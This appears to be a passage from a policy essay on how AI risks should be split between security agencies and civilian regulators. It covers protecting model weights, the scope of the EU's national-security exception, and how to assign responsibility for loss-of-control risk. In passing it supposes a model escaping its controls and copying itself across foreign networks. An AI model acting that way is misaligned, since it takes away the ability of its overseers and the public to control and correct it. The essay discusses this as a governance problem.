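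Even if leaders stopped talking about a race, the institutions they had built would remain. Hansen argues that security practices are especially hard to reverse once they become routine, because nobody has to justify them any more. With AI, these would include export licensing offices, classified contracts and the companies that depend on them.

### A narrow role for security agencies

Security agencies are well suited to handling some dangers. Counterintelligence officers, for example, know far more than product regulators about the secret methods a foreign intelligence service might use to steal model weights. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest a hybrid approach that relies mainly on ordinary politics and risk management but still allows security measures. Security agencies could deal with theft, sabotage and foreign attacks, while civilian regulators could handle testing, product safety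 and discrimination.

Ordinary law can help prevent even the theft of AI models. The EU already requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them against cyberattack. Regulators can set a minimum standard in this way, while intelligence agencies warn companies about particular spies. Security officials would then have a role without being in charge of the whole technology.

The boundary would be difficult to maintain. The national security exception in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* applies only to systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so the law still covers a model that a company sells to both hospitals and an army. But Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing. Governments would have an incentive to classify doubtful cases as national security, where fewer rules apply.

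Protecting model weights can also lead to much broader restrictions. An agency might begin by checking a laboratory's locks and passwords, then vet its staff, exclude foreign researchers and classify the results of safety tests. Each step would have a reasonable justification. For example, a report on how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker. But together, these steps would hide the evidence that the public and other governments need to judge how dangerous AI is.

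Loss of control is the hardest risk to assign to an agency. It involves no foreign enemy, and outside scientists need to see the evidence, so a civilian regulator should probably lead. But if a model were copying itself across foreign networks, the regulator would need help from cyber agencies, much as a health ministry may call in the army during an epidemic. Legislators could list in advance the tasks security agencies may take on, require the publication of safety findings unless there is a specific reason for secrecy, and set an expiry date for any special powers. A determined government could still renew those powers, but it would have to justify them again in public.
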